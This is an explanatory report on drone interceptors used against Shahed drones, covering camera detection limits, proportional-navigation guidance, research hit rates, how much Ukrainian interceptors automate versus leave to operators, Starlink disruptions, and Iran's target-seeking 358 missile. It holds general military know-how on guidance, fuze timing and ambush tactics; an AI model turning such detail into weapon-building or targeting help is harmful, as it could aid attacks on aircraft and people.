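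The dot is small because a distant drone covers very few pixels. Van Hamersveld and colleagues used a camera whose image is 1,280 pixels wide. In that image, a 1.7 m wing is about six pixels across at 300 m and three at 600 m. A bird or a flaw in the image could also produce a three-pixel dot. A narrower lens would enlarge the target but show less sky, so the interceptor would need a better cue. Some fixed-wing interceptors avoid part of this problem by carrying a camera that swivels independently of the aircraft.

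Thermal cameras work fairly well in the dark. They may work even better against jet drones than against propeller drones because jet engines give off much more heat, a Ukrainian drone veteran argued in NV's *Massive thermal footprint leaves Russian turbojet drones exposed to IR interceptors* (2026). A brighter target would be detected sooner, which would make up for some of the time lost to the jet's speed, but only in a clear sky.

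Cloud makes targets harder to find. Oleksandr, who runs an anti-Shahed project at the Ukrainian charity Dignitas, told LB.ua that no camera can yet handle bad weather. An instructor at the same site disagreed, saying he had operated interceptors in hail, heavy snow and fog, but his drones had no automatic target acquisition and he guided them in by hand. Both men could be right if a good pilot can still guide a drone in weather too bad for the software, but neither gave hit rates.

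Detection also depends on the background. Even a few dark or warm pixels stand out against open sky, but trees, roofs and broken cloud produce many similar spots. In the Dutch tests by van Hamersveld and colleagues, the detection software had particular trouble from behind, where the target's profile was very thin and the background was not clear. This is a drawback because approaching from behind gives the pilot the most time. Navigating by camera is difficult over water, which offers almost no landmarks, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine develops AI-powered drones to intercept Shaheds* (2026).

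Russia has also fitted some Shaheds with rear-facing cameras that trigger an evasive maneuver when an interceptor approaches, the company commander told Ukrainska Pravda.

### Lock and terminal guidance

When the software locks on, it marks the target in the picture and follows it from frame to frame. On the Litavr, the guidance system then steers while the operator controls only the speed, according to the Kyiv Post. Other models leave more to the pilot.

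Steering straight at the target is the obvious method, and engineers call it pure pursuit. Against a crossing target it makes the interceptor turn ever harder and usually ends in a chase from behind. Most guided missiles use proportional navigation instead, which depends on the line of sight, the imaginary straight line from the interceptor to the target. If that line keeps pointing in the same direction while the distance shrinks, the two will collide. Sailors use the same rule to recognize an approaching ship that is going to hit them. If the line turns, the interceptor is on course to miss and has to accelerate sideways:

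a = N × V × ω

Here a is the sideways acceleration, N is a constant that the designer chooses, V is the closing speed and ω is the rate at which the line of sight turns, in radians per second. With N = 4, a closing speed of 150 m/s and a line of sight turning at 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) per second, the interceptor needs a sideways acceleration of 30 m/s², or about 3 g. In a chase from behind with a closing speed of 32 m/s, the same rate of turn requires only 6.4 m/s².

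The formula also shows why an early lock is valuable. If the target drifts sideways at 5 m/s, the line of sight turns at 0.01 radians per second from 500 m away and at 0.05 from 100 m. An interceptor that starts correcting at 500 m therefore needs a fifth of the acceleration of one that starts at 100 m. Starting at 100 m also leaves only two-thirds of a second to correct at a closing speed of 150 m/s.

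Cheap interceptors struggle to measure everything the formula needs. A single camera measures direction well but has to estimate distance from the target's apparent size, and closing speed from how quickly that size changes. Van Hamersveld and colleagues tried the textbook formula and found the estimates of closing speed too noisy to use, so they substituted the interceptor's own speed.

Most small interceptors have a camera fixed to the frame. A quadcopter has to tilt to accelerate, and tilting turns the camera, which can push the target out of the picture. A pilot has the same problem when accelerating toward a target that appears as a white dot near the edge of the screen. *ISB-NMPC* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that predicts the flight a short way ahead and chooses a speed and attitude that keep the target in view.

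Processing the camera image also takes time. In *Planar-Sector LOS Guidance for Interception of Agile Targets with Lifting-Wing Quadcopters*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured a delay of 0.13 to 0.16 seconds between an event and the software's report of it. A target moving at 8 m/s travels about 1.2 m in that time. A jet crossing the view at 400 km/h would travel about 17 m, several times the length of a likely target. Their software corrects for the delay by combining each late camera measurement with data from the interceptor's own motion sensors and projecting the result forward to the present.

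### Impact, and what follows a miss

Crews try to hit the front of a Shahed, where its warhead is, because an explosion there destroys the drone in the air. A Shahed that has only lost control may fall on a house and explode. One crew told UNITED24 Media that about 90% of its successful engagements set off the warhead in midair, and that it tries to let Shaheds pass populated areas before attacking.

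Some interceptors explode on the operator's command, often while flying alongside the Shahed or slightly ahead of it. Others ram the target, and pilots say the impact of a P1-SUN alone is often enough to bring it down, according to DroneXL (2026). Crews of fixed-wing interceptors have also sometimes rammed the target when a warhead failed to explode.

Timing the explosion is much easier when the interceptor attacks from behind, because it closes on the target more slowly. If the charge has to explode within 3 m of the target, an interceptor passing straight through that zone at a closing speed of 115 km/h is inside it for about 0.19 seconds. In a head-on attack at 650 km/h, it is inside for 0.03 seconds, about one frame of a camera that takes 30 pictures a second. No person can press a button that precisely, so a head-on attack needs either a direct hit or an automatic trigger.

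The crew may not know the result immediately, because the video ends when the interceptor explodes. Euromaidan Press described one attack on a reconnaissance drone in which radar confirmed the kill minutes later.

After a head-on miss, an interceptor flying at 300 km/h and turning at 3 g needs about nine seconds to reverse direction. A propeller-driven Shahed gets about 450 m farther away in that time, and the interceptor can still catch it if the battery lasts. A jet at 400 km/h gets almost 1 km away and keeps pulling ahead. A miss from behind loses less time because the interceptor is already flying in the target's direction. LB.ua reports that one volunteer made five attempts with an ordinary interceptor at a jet-powered Shahed that was flying in circles, and the Shahed eventually crashed without being hit.

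Multicopters often lack the battery for another attempt, and landing one that carries explosives is dangerous. Bower and Martire describe crews training to make the charge safe before the final approach and to return along a path clear of friendly troops. Fixed-wing interceptors return more easily. One Ukrainian unit flew the same aircraft 50 times without finding a target, according to Ukrainska Pravda. Manufacturers are also automating the second attempt. Yartura's 450 km/h Dancer 4.5.0 is supposed to attack again by itself after missing a reconnaissance drone, according to a press release (*Ukrainian defence tech firm Yartura launches high-speed Dancer 4.5.0 interceptor*, sUAS News, 2026).

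### Hit rates in flight tests

Researchers have published hit rates for camera-guided interception under controlled conditions, which combat reports rarely offer. The main weakness of these tests is that the targets were slow. They flew at up to about 15 m/s, while a propeller-driven Shahed flies at 51 m/s and a jet-powered one at 111 m/s or more.

In *Vision-Based Cooperative MAV-Capturing-MAV* (2025), three drones with cameras and net guns worked without outside control to catch a small commercial drone flying in a circle of 10 m radius at 4 m/s. They caught it in 11 of 17 outdoor trials (65%). The circular path was fairly predictable, so the six misses suggest that the last few meters are difficult even at low speed.

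Liu and colleagues used a less predictable target, a balloon hung from a quadcopter in winds of 3 to 8 m/s. Their interceptor, a quadcopter with a small wing, had to touch the balloon with its camera. It succeeded in 9 of 10 trials while the towing quadcopter hovered. When a pilot flew the towing quadcopter at 6 to 8 m/s on arbitrary escape routes, the interceptor hit the balloon in 7 of 8 trials from 30–50 m, 6 of 8 from 50–70 m and 3 of 5 from farther away. The total is 16 of 21, or 76%, although the paper's text gives 71%. The decline with distance fits the problem of small images and late locks, but five to eight trials per distance are too few to show how steep it is.

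Hong and colleagues' controller succeeded in 26 of 30 simulated interceptions (86.7%). In an outdoor test, their quadcopter detected a 30 cm target from about 150 m away and reached 17 m/s on the approach. The simulated success rate is weak evidence of how the controller would cope with clouds or birds. The outdoor flight is better evidence of how far away the quadcopter can recognize a target, because 150 m is a long way to see something that small.

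The work by van Hamersveld and colleagues comes closest to a real interception. It uses a fixed-wing interceptor that can reach about 40 m/s. A neural network, trained by trial and error in simulation, turns the camera's estimate of the target's position directly into throttle and control-surface commands. In simulation, the network hit 83% of targets when it approached from behind and 58% head-on. Pure pursuit hit only 34% head-on, but it hit 92% of fast targets that flew straight, compared with 70% for the network.

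The team then tested the interceptor at an airfield in the Netherlands, starting with virtual targets that software drew into its camera image so that they would not mistake a detection failure for a steering failure. Against a virtual target moving at 8 m/s, the interceptor came within 3 m in four of eight attempts. It missed by 5.6 m and 7.3 m in two others, and the team aborted the remaining two when it steered away, probably because its estimate of the target's position was wrong.

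The team counted three successes in six attempts against a real aircraft whose pilot was trying to evade the interceptor. These were close approaches that the pilots broke off to avoid a collision. The distances, estimated from camera images, were roughly 3, 6 and 8 m, although the interceptor probably came closer after two of the images were taken. Only one of the three would be close to a hit by the 3 m standard of the virtual tests. A person had to aim the interceptor and confirm a detection on the video before switching on the network, so the tests cover the end of an interception and not the search.

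In one of the failed attempts, the interceptor chased a bird or another aircraft, which the people watching the video also mistook for the target drone. The interceptor's training had not included any wrong targets. By the sixth second of the chase, its software had lost sight of the object for 3.7 seconds, but it kept flying toward where the object should have been. Doing this had helped it in one of the successful attempts, when it lost sight of its target for a shorter time.

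## Which steps of an interception still need a person?

In the Dutch tests, a person had to aim the interceptor and confirm what it had found before the software took over. Several Ukrainian companies have automated those steps, and a few of their interceptors fly from takeoff to impact without a pilot. A person still chooses or approves the target on the main models, and the models differ mostly in when the person does this.

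### The last seconds came first

Without automation, the pilot of a Sting interceptor wears video goggles, steers the drone into a Shahed by hand and sets off the explosive with a manual trigger, according to DroneXL (2026). Each interceptor therefore occupies one pilot for its whole flight.

Software took over the final approach first, probably because this step needs little more than a camera and a small computer on the drone. For example, a pilot flies the American Merops to within sight of the target, and the drone then homes in by itself.

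The software on the P1-SUN, built by the Ukrainian company SkyFall, does slightly more. In a demonstration that New York Times reporters attended, it detected a replica Shahed long before the pilot could have and marked it with a green square. The pilot flew closer until he could make out the target's shape, ordered the software to follow it and let go of the controls. He then pressed a button to strike, DroneXL reports.

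SkyFall trained this software on more than 10,000 videos of real interceptions because it could never fly enough decoys to replace them. Dozens of companies also train software on the videos, according to a report reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2026). Such videos mostly show Shaheds, so the software probably learns to recognize what to attack better than what to leave alone, which is a good reason for the pilot to look at the shape first.

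SkyFall counted dozens of AI-assisted strikes between November 2025 and June 2026, among thousands of interceptions overall, so at most a few percent of its interceptions used the software.

The flight to the target area was harder to automate. A sergeant in a Ukrainian anti-drone platoon said getting an interceptor into position is harder than the homing that follows, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine’s autonomous Shahed killer costs $3,500 per unit* (2026). During this flight, the camera can't see the target yet, so the software needs live radar data and a way to navigate when Russia jams GPS.

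### The MaXon interceptor

MaXon Systems, a Kyiv startup founded in early 2025, automated that flight too. In trials that year, it found that ordinary interceptors worked well in good weather with a skilled pilot and much worse otherwise. Crews flying by video could also attack only one drone at a time. In response, the company built a small fixed-wing interceptor that costs about $3,500 and carries a 1 kg warhead.

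Defence Blog, drawing on an interview that MaXon's chief executive Oleksiy Solntsev gave to the Ukrainian outlet Defender Media, describes an interception like this:

1. The operator presses a button. The interceptor takes off, climbs to a preset altitude and waits.
2. The operator watches a display of radar data, selects a drone on it and presses Start.
3. The interceptor flies to the target on autopilot, using beacons and its own sensors instead of GPS. The operator can choose the speed and method of approach.
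4. Near the target, software from an unnamed Dutch company finds the Shahed in the camera image, locks on and steers the interceptor into it.

The operator can cancel the attack at any moment, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian AI Interceptors Are Now Downing Russian Shahed Drones Autonomously*.

This makes it a loitering interceptor that can cruise for up to 70 minutes, but a person assigns it a particular drone to attack, so it does not hunt autonomously.

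Autonomy mainly saves the operator's time. At 225 km/h, the middle of its usual pursuit speed range, the interceptor needs about five minutes and 20 seconds to fly 20 km. A pilot would be busy throughout, whereas selecting a target and pressing Start might take ten seconds. One operator could then send out several interceptors while the first was still flying. MaXon wants a remote command post to work this way, according to Tech.eu's *MaXon Systems secures funding to build autonomous air defence* (2026).

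The combat trials are weak evidence of how one operator would manage ten interceptors, because the documented ones involved single targets, according to razomua.media's *One Click—and the Drone Flies Itself*. Ukraine's 12th Separate Special Purpose Center tested the interceptor in Kharkiv Oblast, and Solntsev reported several confirmed kills. The date of the first interceptions is uncertain. DroneXL puts the first confirmed ones on 8 June 2026, the day Mykhailo Fedorov, then defense minister, announced them, while UNITED24 Media dates the first report to 22 May.

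Solntsev has estimated that 20 to 25 MaXon systems could protect all of Kyiv. With a working radius of 30 km, one launch site would cover about 2,830 km², more than three times the area of the city. His estimate therefore makes sense only if most of those systems are meant to handle many drones at once. They would also be limited to propeller-driven targets, since the interceptor's top speed is 300 km/h. MaXon is working on a faster version for jet-powered ones.

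### What "95% automated" counts

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *Next-generation interceptors* that the technology automates 95% of the interception cycle, from launching the interceptor to destroying the Shahed. The ministry doesn't explain how the figure was calculated.

The 5% makes more sense as a share of time than as a share of stages or actions. Five percent of a flight lasting five minutes and 20 seconds is 16 seconds, which is roughly how long a person might take to pick a target and give the order. It can't be a count of the stages that Solntsev lists (launch, flight to the target area and terminal guidance), because software carries out all three. Two button presses would be 5% of the actions only if the whole interception had 40.

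Another possible origin is Defence Blog's report that the Kharkiv test showed "90 to 95 percent autonomous interceptions", with pilots making only minor manual corrections. This could mean that pilots flew a small part of each interception, or that they stepped in during one out of every ten or twenty. In the second case, the percentage would mean little after only a handful of attempts.

The 95% figure is easy to misread, whatever it measures. *Ukraine's interceptor identifies and strikes Shaheds with no human control* (Udinmwen, 2026) covers the same test, but its summary contradicts the title by referring to 5% human control. The 95% reported for Merops is a hit rate, not the share of the work done by software.

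The share of time or actions left to a person is also a poor measure of how much that person controls. The operator's few seconds matter more than the five minutes of flying because they determine what the weapon will try to destroy. If the software steers badly, the interceptor misses, and Ukraine loses $3,500 and perhaps the chance to stop the Shahed. But when the operator has selected a friendly aircraft by mistake, good steering makes the interceptor more likely to hit it.

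Software can still affect that choice, because the camera may lock onto a different aircraft from the one the operator selected on the radar display. This hardly matters if both are Shaheds, but it is a serious error if the other one is a friendly interceptor, which is more likely when one operator has several in the air.

The option to cancel helps only if the operator is watching the video and has time to react. If an interceptor flying at 250 km/h chases a propeller-driven Shahed from behind, the operator has about 28 seconds over the last 500 m, compared with about four seconds in a head-on attack.

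### When other interceptors ask for a decision

With the newest version of the Litavr, made by the Ukrainian company F-Drones, the operator decides whether to attack after the interceptor has locked on to the target. The interceptor needs only the target's coordinates, which can come from any radar, according to LB.ua's *F-Drones unveils what it says is world's first fully autonomous quadcopter interceptor*. The operator presses Start, and the interceptor takes off, catches up with the target and locks on. Several hundred meters away, it slows down and keeps tracking until the operator presses Intercept.

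The Litavr's operator can approve an object that the interceptor's camera has already found, while the MaXon operator gives the order before the camera can see anything. The Litavr's method protects better against a wrong lock, but it requires a working link at the end of the flight, where hills or jamming are most likely to interrupt it. It also takes up the operator's time. If ten Litavrs reach their targets within the same minute, one operator has six seconds for each.

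The Latvian Blaze also waits for approval near the target, but it automates the launch as well. The defense publication Janes reports that radar detection triggers takeoff without an order. Once the Blaze is within striking range, the operator chooses whether it should attack, return to base or destroy itself. An unnecessary launch costs little if the interceptor returns.

Defence Blog's *Ukrainian firm develops AI drone hunter that re-engages until target is hit* reports that Yartura's Dancer 4.5.0 demonstrated an automatic second attack in its first flight tests. At its top speed of 450 km/h, turning at 3 g, the interceptor would take about 27 seconds to fly a full circle. A propeller-driven Shahed flies about 1.4 km in that time, so the software has to find it again and recognize it as the same object. If two Shaheds are flying together, the interceptor may attack the other one on its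 second pass, based on a decision the operator made about the first.

| | MaXon | Litavr | P1-SUN with SkyFall's software | Dancer 4.5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it may act | Within 30 km | Up to 65 km | Up to 30 km for the JetKiller version | Up to 30 km |
| For how long | Up to 70 minutes | – | 15 minutes for the JetKiller version | – |
| Kinds of target | Propeller-driven Shaheds | Aircraft at the coordinates supplied | Shahed-type drones | Shahed-type, reconnaissance and small tactical drones |
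| Who selects the target | The operator, on a radar display | The operator approves it near the end | The pilot, on video | The operator, before the first pass |
| Attack again or choose another | Has enough energy for a second target | – | – | Attacks again by itself |
| Recall | The operator can cancel until impact | Holds off until the operator approves | The pilot can withhold the strike order | – |
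| Use so far | Several combat kills | Test footage, with combat trials still to come | Dozens of AI-assisted combat strikes | Flight tests |

The ranges and flight times are manufacturers' figures. There is the least evidence of combat use for the most autonomous interceptors. By comparison, the manually flown Sting has brought down more than 3,900 drones since May 2025, according to razomua.media.

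Less is public about Octopus, a family of interceptors that Ukraine's defense ministry says is built to hunt Shahed-type drones, according to OKDiario. "Hunt" here refers to the kind of target and does not indicate whether a person selects it.

Russia's Yolka is a small interceptor that a soldier fires from a hand-held launcher. Like a shoulder-fired missile, it reportedly homes in on a drone that the soldier aimed at before launch. If so, a person selects the target but may have no way to call the Yolka back, though its short range limits the harm from a mistake. One crew hits several Ukrainian drones a day with another Russian interceptor, the hand-launched Sokol-I, according to a Russian defense ministry statement reported by Rozouvan (2026) in *Russia's Sokol-I interceptor used against Ukraine's Leleka, Blyskavka, Hornet UAVs*. If the ministry is right, that rate is evidence that the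 Sokol-I works, but not that it works without a pilot.

### Pilots hundreds of kilometers away

Ukraine can also get more from its existing pilots by letting them fly interceptors from another location. SkyFall says it can build 50,000 interceptors a month, and that training enough skilled pilots is the harder problem.

Suppose ten launch sites have one pilot each and an attack passes near only two of them. If pilots can fly interceptors only from their own site, eight of them wait. Remote control lets all ten fly interceptors from the two sites, but however good the connection is, they can still fly only ten at once, a limit that autonomy raises.

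Fedorov announced that remotely controlled interceptors had destroyed targets "hundreds and thousands of kilometers" from the pilots, according to Ukrinform's *Ukraine launches new level of air defense*. The interceptors themselves still take off near the Shahed's route. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes Ukraine as the first country to introduce this kind of control systematically.

Remote control needs a fast, reliable link, and many Ukrainian drones rely on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Ordinary Starlink terminals in Ukraine lose their connection at speeds above about 70 km/h. SpaceX introduced this limit after it blocked Russian use in the occupied territories. Ukrainian forces had accounts without the limit through Starshield, the military version of the service.

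On the night of 14 October 2026, those accounts began to lose their connections too. Units reported failures at speeds between 72 and 161 km/h, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). The next day SpaceX raised the threshold to 160 km/h, which was still too slow for an interceptor to chase even a propeller-driven Shahed. The limit applied to moving terminals, so an interceptor carrying one would lose its link, while one using a local radio connected to a ground terminal should have kept it.

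According to *What to know about Starshield and why its disruption rattled Ukraine’s forces* (Kullab, 2026), commanders reported lost drones and disrupted missions, though some units were back to normal by 15 October. The cause remains disputed. Militarnyi reports that SpaceX acted at the request of the White House, while The Telegraph reported that Elon Musk personally initiated the restrictions. President Zelensky confirmed on 24 October that speeds had returned to normal.

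Ukraine's interception rate for jet-powered drones fell from 77% to about 74% during the disruption, according to an ISW analysis reported in The New Voice of Ukraine's *ISW finds Ukraine’s jet-drone defenses remain strong despite Starshield problems* (2026). At October's average of roughly 126 jets a day, a three-percentage-point drop over 11 days would let about 40 more through.

The drop in interception rates is a poor measure of how much interceptors depend on Starlink. F-16s and gun turrets also shoot at jet-powered drones and may have made up for some of the loss, and service recovered at different times in different units. According to Euronews' *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (2026), some air defense units were reporting rates of around 80%, so the differences between units may have been as large as the drop.

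Wild Hornets, which makes the Sting, responded by rethinking its plans for air-launched interceptors. Its spokesman pointed to interest in the European satellite operator Eutelsat (Vivdych, 2026, *Starlink slowdown makes Ukraine’s Shahed-hunting drone maker rethink air-launched interceptors*). A second satellite provider would keep the pilot in control and reduce dependence on one American company.

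More autonomy would also reduce dependence on the link. An interceptor that navigates by itself and recognizes its target could finish an attack after the link fails, as long as a person had already given the order, but the operator could no longer cancel the attack. The Litavr avoids this problem by waiting for approval, so it would not attack the Shahed if the link broke before approval arrived.

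The two approaches are also starting to merge. F-Drones says an operator can approve a Litavr attack from anywhere in the world. MaXon plans to let one operator manage several launch sites from tens or hundreds of kilometers away. Solntsev compares this to a Patriot battery, where one command center controls separate launchers.

### Rules and plans for choosing targets

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets in the final stages of interception, according to the August 2026 UNITED24 Media article *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* The article also reports that Ukraine has no official policy on deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons, so these are probably internal ministry rules without a wider public framework.

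Litavr and Blaze easily meet the requirement to verify the target in the final stage, because their operators approve the target near the end. MaXon's operator gives the order several minutes earlier, so to meet the requirement he would have to check the video before impact and cancel the attack if something looked wrong. This last check would be supervision rather than approval, because the attack would continue if he did nothing.

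Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that keeping a human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument". He thinks operators face constant pressure to defer to the speed and authority of AI. His objection is strongest where software proposes a target and a person has seconds to agree, as could happen with several Litavrs at once. It is weaker for the MaXon interceptor, whose operator picks a drone from the radar display without a recommendation, but it would grow stronger if the display began to rank targets.

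Officials say they want to keep people in charge. In March 2026 the ministry opened a military AI center called A1, which describes its approach as "human in the loop". Its director, Danylo Tsvok, discussed its work in LB.ua's *Питання не в тому як досягти 100 автономності* ("The question is not how to achieve 100% autonomy", 2026). Senior Lieutenant Oleksandr Vorobiov, an air defense officer, said in April in CSIS's *Adapting Under Fire* (2026) that a person should always have the last word.

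AIDirectory's *Ukraine plans AI-guided air defense system for mid-2026* reports that the ministry has also been planning a nationwide AI-guided air defense system, originally for mid-2026. One announced aim is to predict attacks faster from battlefield data. Captain Max Maslii, who helps defend Kyiv, said at the CSIS event that Ukraine already used AI to analyze likely attack patterns. Defence Matters, citing another outlet's analysis, expected the plan to combine camera guidance for interceptors with more centralized management of their attacks. OKDiario describes software that would flag the most dangerous objects and guide interceptors to them.

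These descriptions most closely match automatic target assignment, in which software decides which interceptor should attack which drone. There are more than 3.6 million ways to pair ten interceptors with ten drones, and software can quickly find one that keeps the flights short. If an operator has already ordered attacks on all ten drones, the software decides only which interceptor attacks each one.

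If ten interceptors face 30 drones, assigning interceptors to targets also determines which 20 drones are left for other defenses. An operator might approve all 30 as targets and still have no say in whether the software protects a power station or a rail depot first. People could set those priorities beforehand, but the software would still choose each drone by applying them.

None of these official statements commits Ukraine to letting software order an attack. The closest step being tested is SkyFall's system, which DroneXL reports would launch interceptors automatically when radar detects an attack, so that one pilot could oversee several engagements. The pilot would still order each strike, although developers and commanders now describe this as more an ethical choice than a technical necessity.

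## Which counter-drone weapons search for targets on their own?

Unlike the main Ukrainian interceptors, Iran's 358 missile, designed to shoot down drones and helicopters, apparently uses software to choose its targets. It is also older than those interceptors. The US Navy found two 358s in November 2019 on a boat smuggling weapons to Yemen, more than five years before the Sting's first kills.

### How the 358 works

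The 358 missile is about 2.7 m long and weighs around 50 kg, according to VnExpress' *Mẫu tên lửa 'thợ săn thầm lặng' giúp Iran phục kích UAV* (2026), a Vietnamese article on how Iran uses it to ambush American drones. Its launcher can be very simple. In 2021 Iraqi authorities found a 358 with a crude launch rail on a base weighed down with cinder blocks, according to TWZ's *Bizarre Iranian ‘Loitering SAM’ Shown To Russian Defense Minister*.

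A solid-fuel rocket accelerates the missile and then falls away. A small jet engine then carries it to an area the crew chose before launch. A United Nations panel found that the jet engines in missiles seized on their way to Yemen came from a Dutch company, AMT Netherlands (Binnie, 2021). Once it reaches the chosen area, the missile flies in a figure eight and searches for aircraft. If its infrared seeker detects one, the missile steers toward it, and a laser sensor sets off a 10 kg fragmentation warhead when the target is close enough, according to the Open Source Munitions Portal, a public database of weapons. If it finds nothing, it keeps circling until it runs out of fuel.

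VnExpress gives the 358 a top speed of about 740 km/h, a flight time of 30 to 60 minutes and a range of up to 150 km. The Washington Times (2024), citing the US Defense Intelligence Agency, gives the same range for the Saqr, a nearly identical missile that Iran supplied to the Houthi movement in Yemen. At top speed, the 358 would need about 12 minutes to fly 150 km, which would leave 18 to 48 minutes to search. A circle with a radius of 150 km covers about 70,700 km², or 36 times the area a Sting can reach.

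One missile can search only a small part of that area. A missile flying at 740 km/h and turning at 2 g takes a little over two minutes to complete a figure eight. A drone flying at 300 km/h covers 11 km in that time, so it could cross the missile's path while the seeker points the other way. Crews can improve their chances by sending several missiles or by choosing places where drones regularly fly. American MQ-9 Reapers, large propeller-driven drones used for surveillance and attack, are good targets for this kind of ambush because they are slow and have flown often around the Strait of Hormuz.

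The 358 also helps a defender who can't rely on radar. It emits no radar signal, so it doesn't trigger an aircraft's radar warning receivers. TWZ points out that crews could send it to a likely flight path without any advanced sensors on the ground. Not needing radar probably matters more to Iran than saturation does. American and Israeli aircraft have attacked its radars and missile sites, and a few Reapers circling over a strait are too few to overwhelm air defenses.

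### Who selects the target?

The evidence that the 358 selects its own targets comes largely from American officials. An unnamed US military official told the New York Times in 2020 that the missile flies in a figure eight looking for targets, and Janes repeated the description that month. The design supports this account, because the missile carries half an hour of spare fuel that it would have little use for if it only had to fly to a known aircraft.

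Exactly how the missile recognizes an aircraft is unclear. It has a seeker in its nose and a ring of sensors around its body. TWZ suggests that the ring might detect the aircraft first and point the seeker at it, or that part of the ring might just be the fuse that sets off the warhead. The Open Source Munitions Portal says thermal cameras on the ground also help scan the area, in which case some missiles may receive an outside cue.

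At least one 358 had a prominent antenna on its back, which TWZ thinks could allow basic control from the ground. DefenseMirror's *Iranian Loitering Munition "Product-358" Intercepts Turkish Aksungar UAV over Syria* (2024) describes an antenna near the seeker and infers that an operator can adjust the missile's path near the end of its flight.

Better evidence of a data link came in November 2026, when Iranian media published infrared video of an attack on an MQ-9. The camera was on the missile, which exploded, so the missile must have transmitted the video before impact. This doesn't show that the missile can also receive commands, but if it can, an operator could choose the target on a screen.

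If the 358 works as the official described it in 2020, it meets the definition of autonomous hunting, because its crew chooses an area and a general kind of target and the software chooses the particular aircraft. A version with a two-way link could work the same way, or its operator could approve each attack, which would make it only a loitering weapon. Like the Altius, the same missile might work either way, depending on its orders.

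The later 359 probably belongs in the same category. According to Fenix Insight's *Project 359 Loitering Surface-to-Air Missile*, Iran first deployed the 359 in January 2025 as a further development of the 358.

### What the 358 has shot down

For several years there was little sign that the 358 missile worked. The American official said in 2020 that 358s had been fired at American drones over Yemen, but the UN panel found no evidence of their use there, Binnie reports. When Iran showed the missile to Russia's defense minister in 2023, TWZ found no hard evidence that it had shot anything down.

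Claims have multiplied since then:

- Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group that Iran supports, released video of attacks on two Israeli drones, a Hermes 900 and a Hermes 450. Defence Blog reports that it is believed to have used the 358.
- DefenseMirror reports that Kurdish-led forces in Syria shot down a Turkish Aksungur drone with one. Its source is a Russian Telegram channel, and it doesn't know when or where this happened.
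- Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) said it shot down an MQ-9 over the Strait of Hormuz on 3 November 2026. It mentioned only a new air defense system, but VnExpress reports that experts identified a 358 or 359 from the video.

The November attack is the best documented of the three. The video shows the missile closing slowly on the drone's rear engine. The slow approach and the live pictures fit the 358 better than a conventional anti-aircraft missile, but the identification comes from outside experts. Israel's military confirmed that a surface-to-air missile brought down one of its drones over Lebanon, according to Israel National News, but didn't name the type of missile.

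Total MQ-9 losses don't show how well the 358 performs either. The United States had lost at least 45 MQ-9s in operations against Iran by mid-August 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. Some of them crashed because the link to their operators failed, an American official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

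By 23 November, the IRGC had claimed to have downed 58 MQ-9s and 20 older MQ-1s, according to the Iranian state media report *Iran Army downs another enemy reconnaissance drone over Strait of Hormuz* (PressTV, 2026). The MQ-9 figure is plausible because it is only 13 higher than the American count from three months earlier. The MQ-1 figure is harder to believe because the American briefing, updated in October, lists three losses. Neither side says how many of these aircraft the 358 missile hit.

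Even a low success rate could be worthwhile for Iran. The Inquirer puts the potential cost of the lost Reapers at more than $1.3 billion, about $29 million for each of the 45 aircraft. Reports put the price of a 358 below $90,000. At those prices, Iran could fire 300 missiles for each Reaper it destroyed and still spend less than the United States lost. A defender using 358s against $35,000 Shaheds would spend more than the attacker even if every shot hit.

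### Did a 358 damage an F-35?

On 19 March 2026, an American F-35A fighter made an emergency landing after a mission over Iran. The EurAsian Times opinion article *F-35 Down! Iran’s $90K Drone-Missile Hybrid* (2026) reports a "growing consensus" among analysts that a 358 missile had hit it. One of them, Can Kasapoğlu of the Hudson Institute, called the missile a "natural culprit" because its heat-seeking camera doesn't alert the F-35's radar-warning receivers.

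There is good evidence that something hit the aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Pilot Suffered Shrapnel Wounds after F-35 Hit Over Iran* reports the hit as fact, and the Congressional Research Service lists the aircraft as reportedly damaged by Iranian ground fire. The weapon's identity is much less certain. The EurAsian Times article acknowledges that Iran had not named the weapon and that the American investigation was unfinished.

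The IRGC released a video that it said showed the attack. TWZ's *USAF F-35 Makes Emergency Landing After Allegedly Being Hit by Iranian Fire* says the footage, if genuine, points to a passive sensor, which detects heat or light without sending out a signal. That would fit the 358, but Iran has other air defenses that use passive infrared sensors, so the video isn't enough to identify the weapon.

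One reason to doubt the claim is that the 358 is too slow to chase a fighter. DefenseMirror analyzed a similar case involving an F-16 and concluded that the missile could hit the jet only if the launch crew had already fired it into the airspace ahead. A 358 already circling in the F-35's path could have hit it, but that would have taken luck or a good guess about the route. Until the United States or Iran identifies the weapon, the incident is not evidence that autonomous hunting works against fighters.

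An American official told Axios that an Iranian drone hit an Apache over the Strait of Hormuz in June 2026, and that investigators had not determined whether the collision was intentional (*Trump vows response after Iran downs U.S. helicopter*, 2026). Helicopters are among the 358's intended targets, but the official didn't mention the missile, so this account doesn't show that it was involved.

### Coyote and Roadrunner

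Raytheon's Coyote Block 3NK is a small American drone that can also wait in the air, but it receives its cues from a ground radar. "NK" stands for "non-kinetic", meaning it disables drones without hitting them or exploding. Raytheon hasn't disclosed how it does this, but journalists think it probably uses high-power microwaves, which can damage or disrupt electronics.

The first major test took place in 2021 at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. The Coyote defeated ten drones of varying size and maneuverability, with support from Raytheon's KuRFS radar, according to Hughes (2021). Sterenfeld (2021), in *Raytheon tests non-kinetic counter-drone technology*, adds that the team recovered and reused a Coyote during the same event for the first time.

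In February 2026, Raytheon announced that the Coyote had defeated several drone swarms in another test with the US Army, according to ASDNews' *Raytheon's Non-Kinetic Coyote Variant Defeats Multiple Drone Swarms* (2026), which reprints the company's press release. *Raytheon’s Recoverable Coyote Block 3NK Downs Drone Swarms in U.S. Army Tests*, from the news aggregator Particle, dates the trials to October 2025 and reports that the Coyote downed at least ten drones before a net caught it. That number may be wrong, because it matches the 2021 result and a summary could easily have mixed up the two tests.

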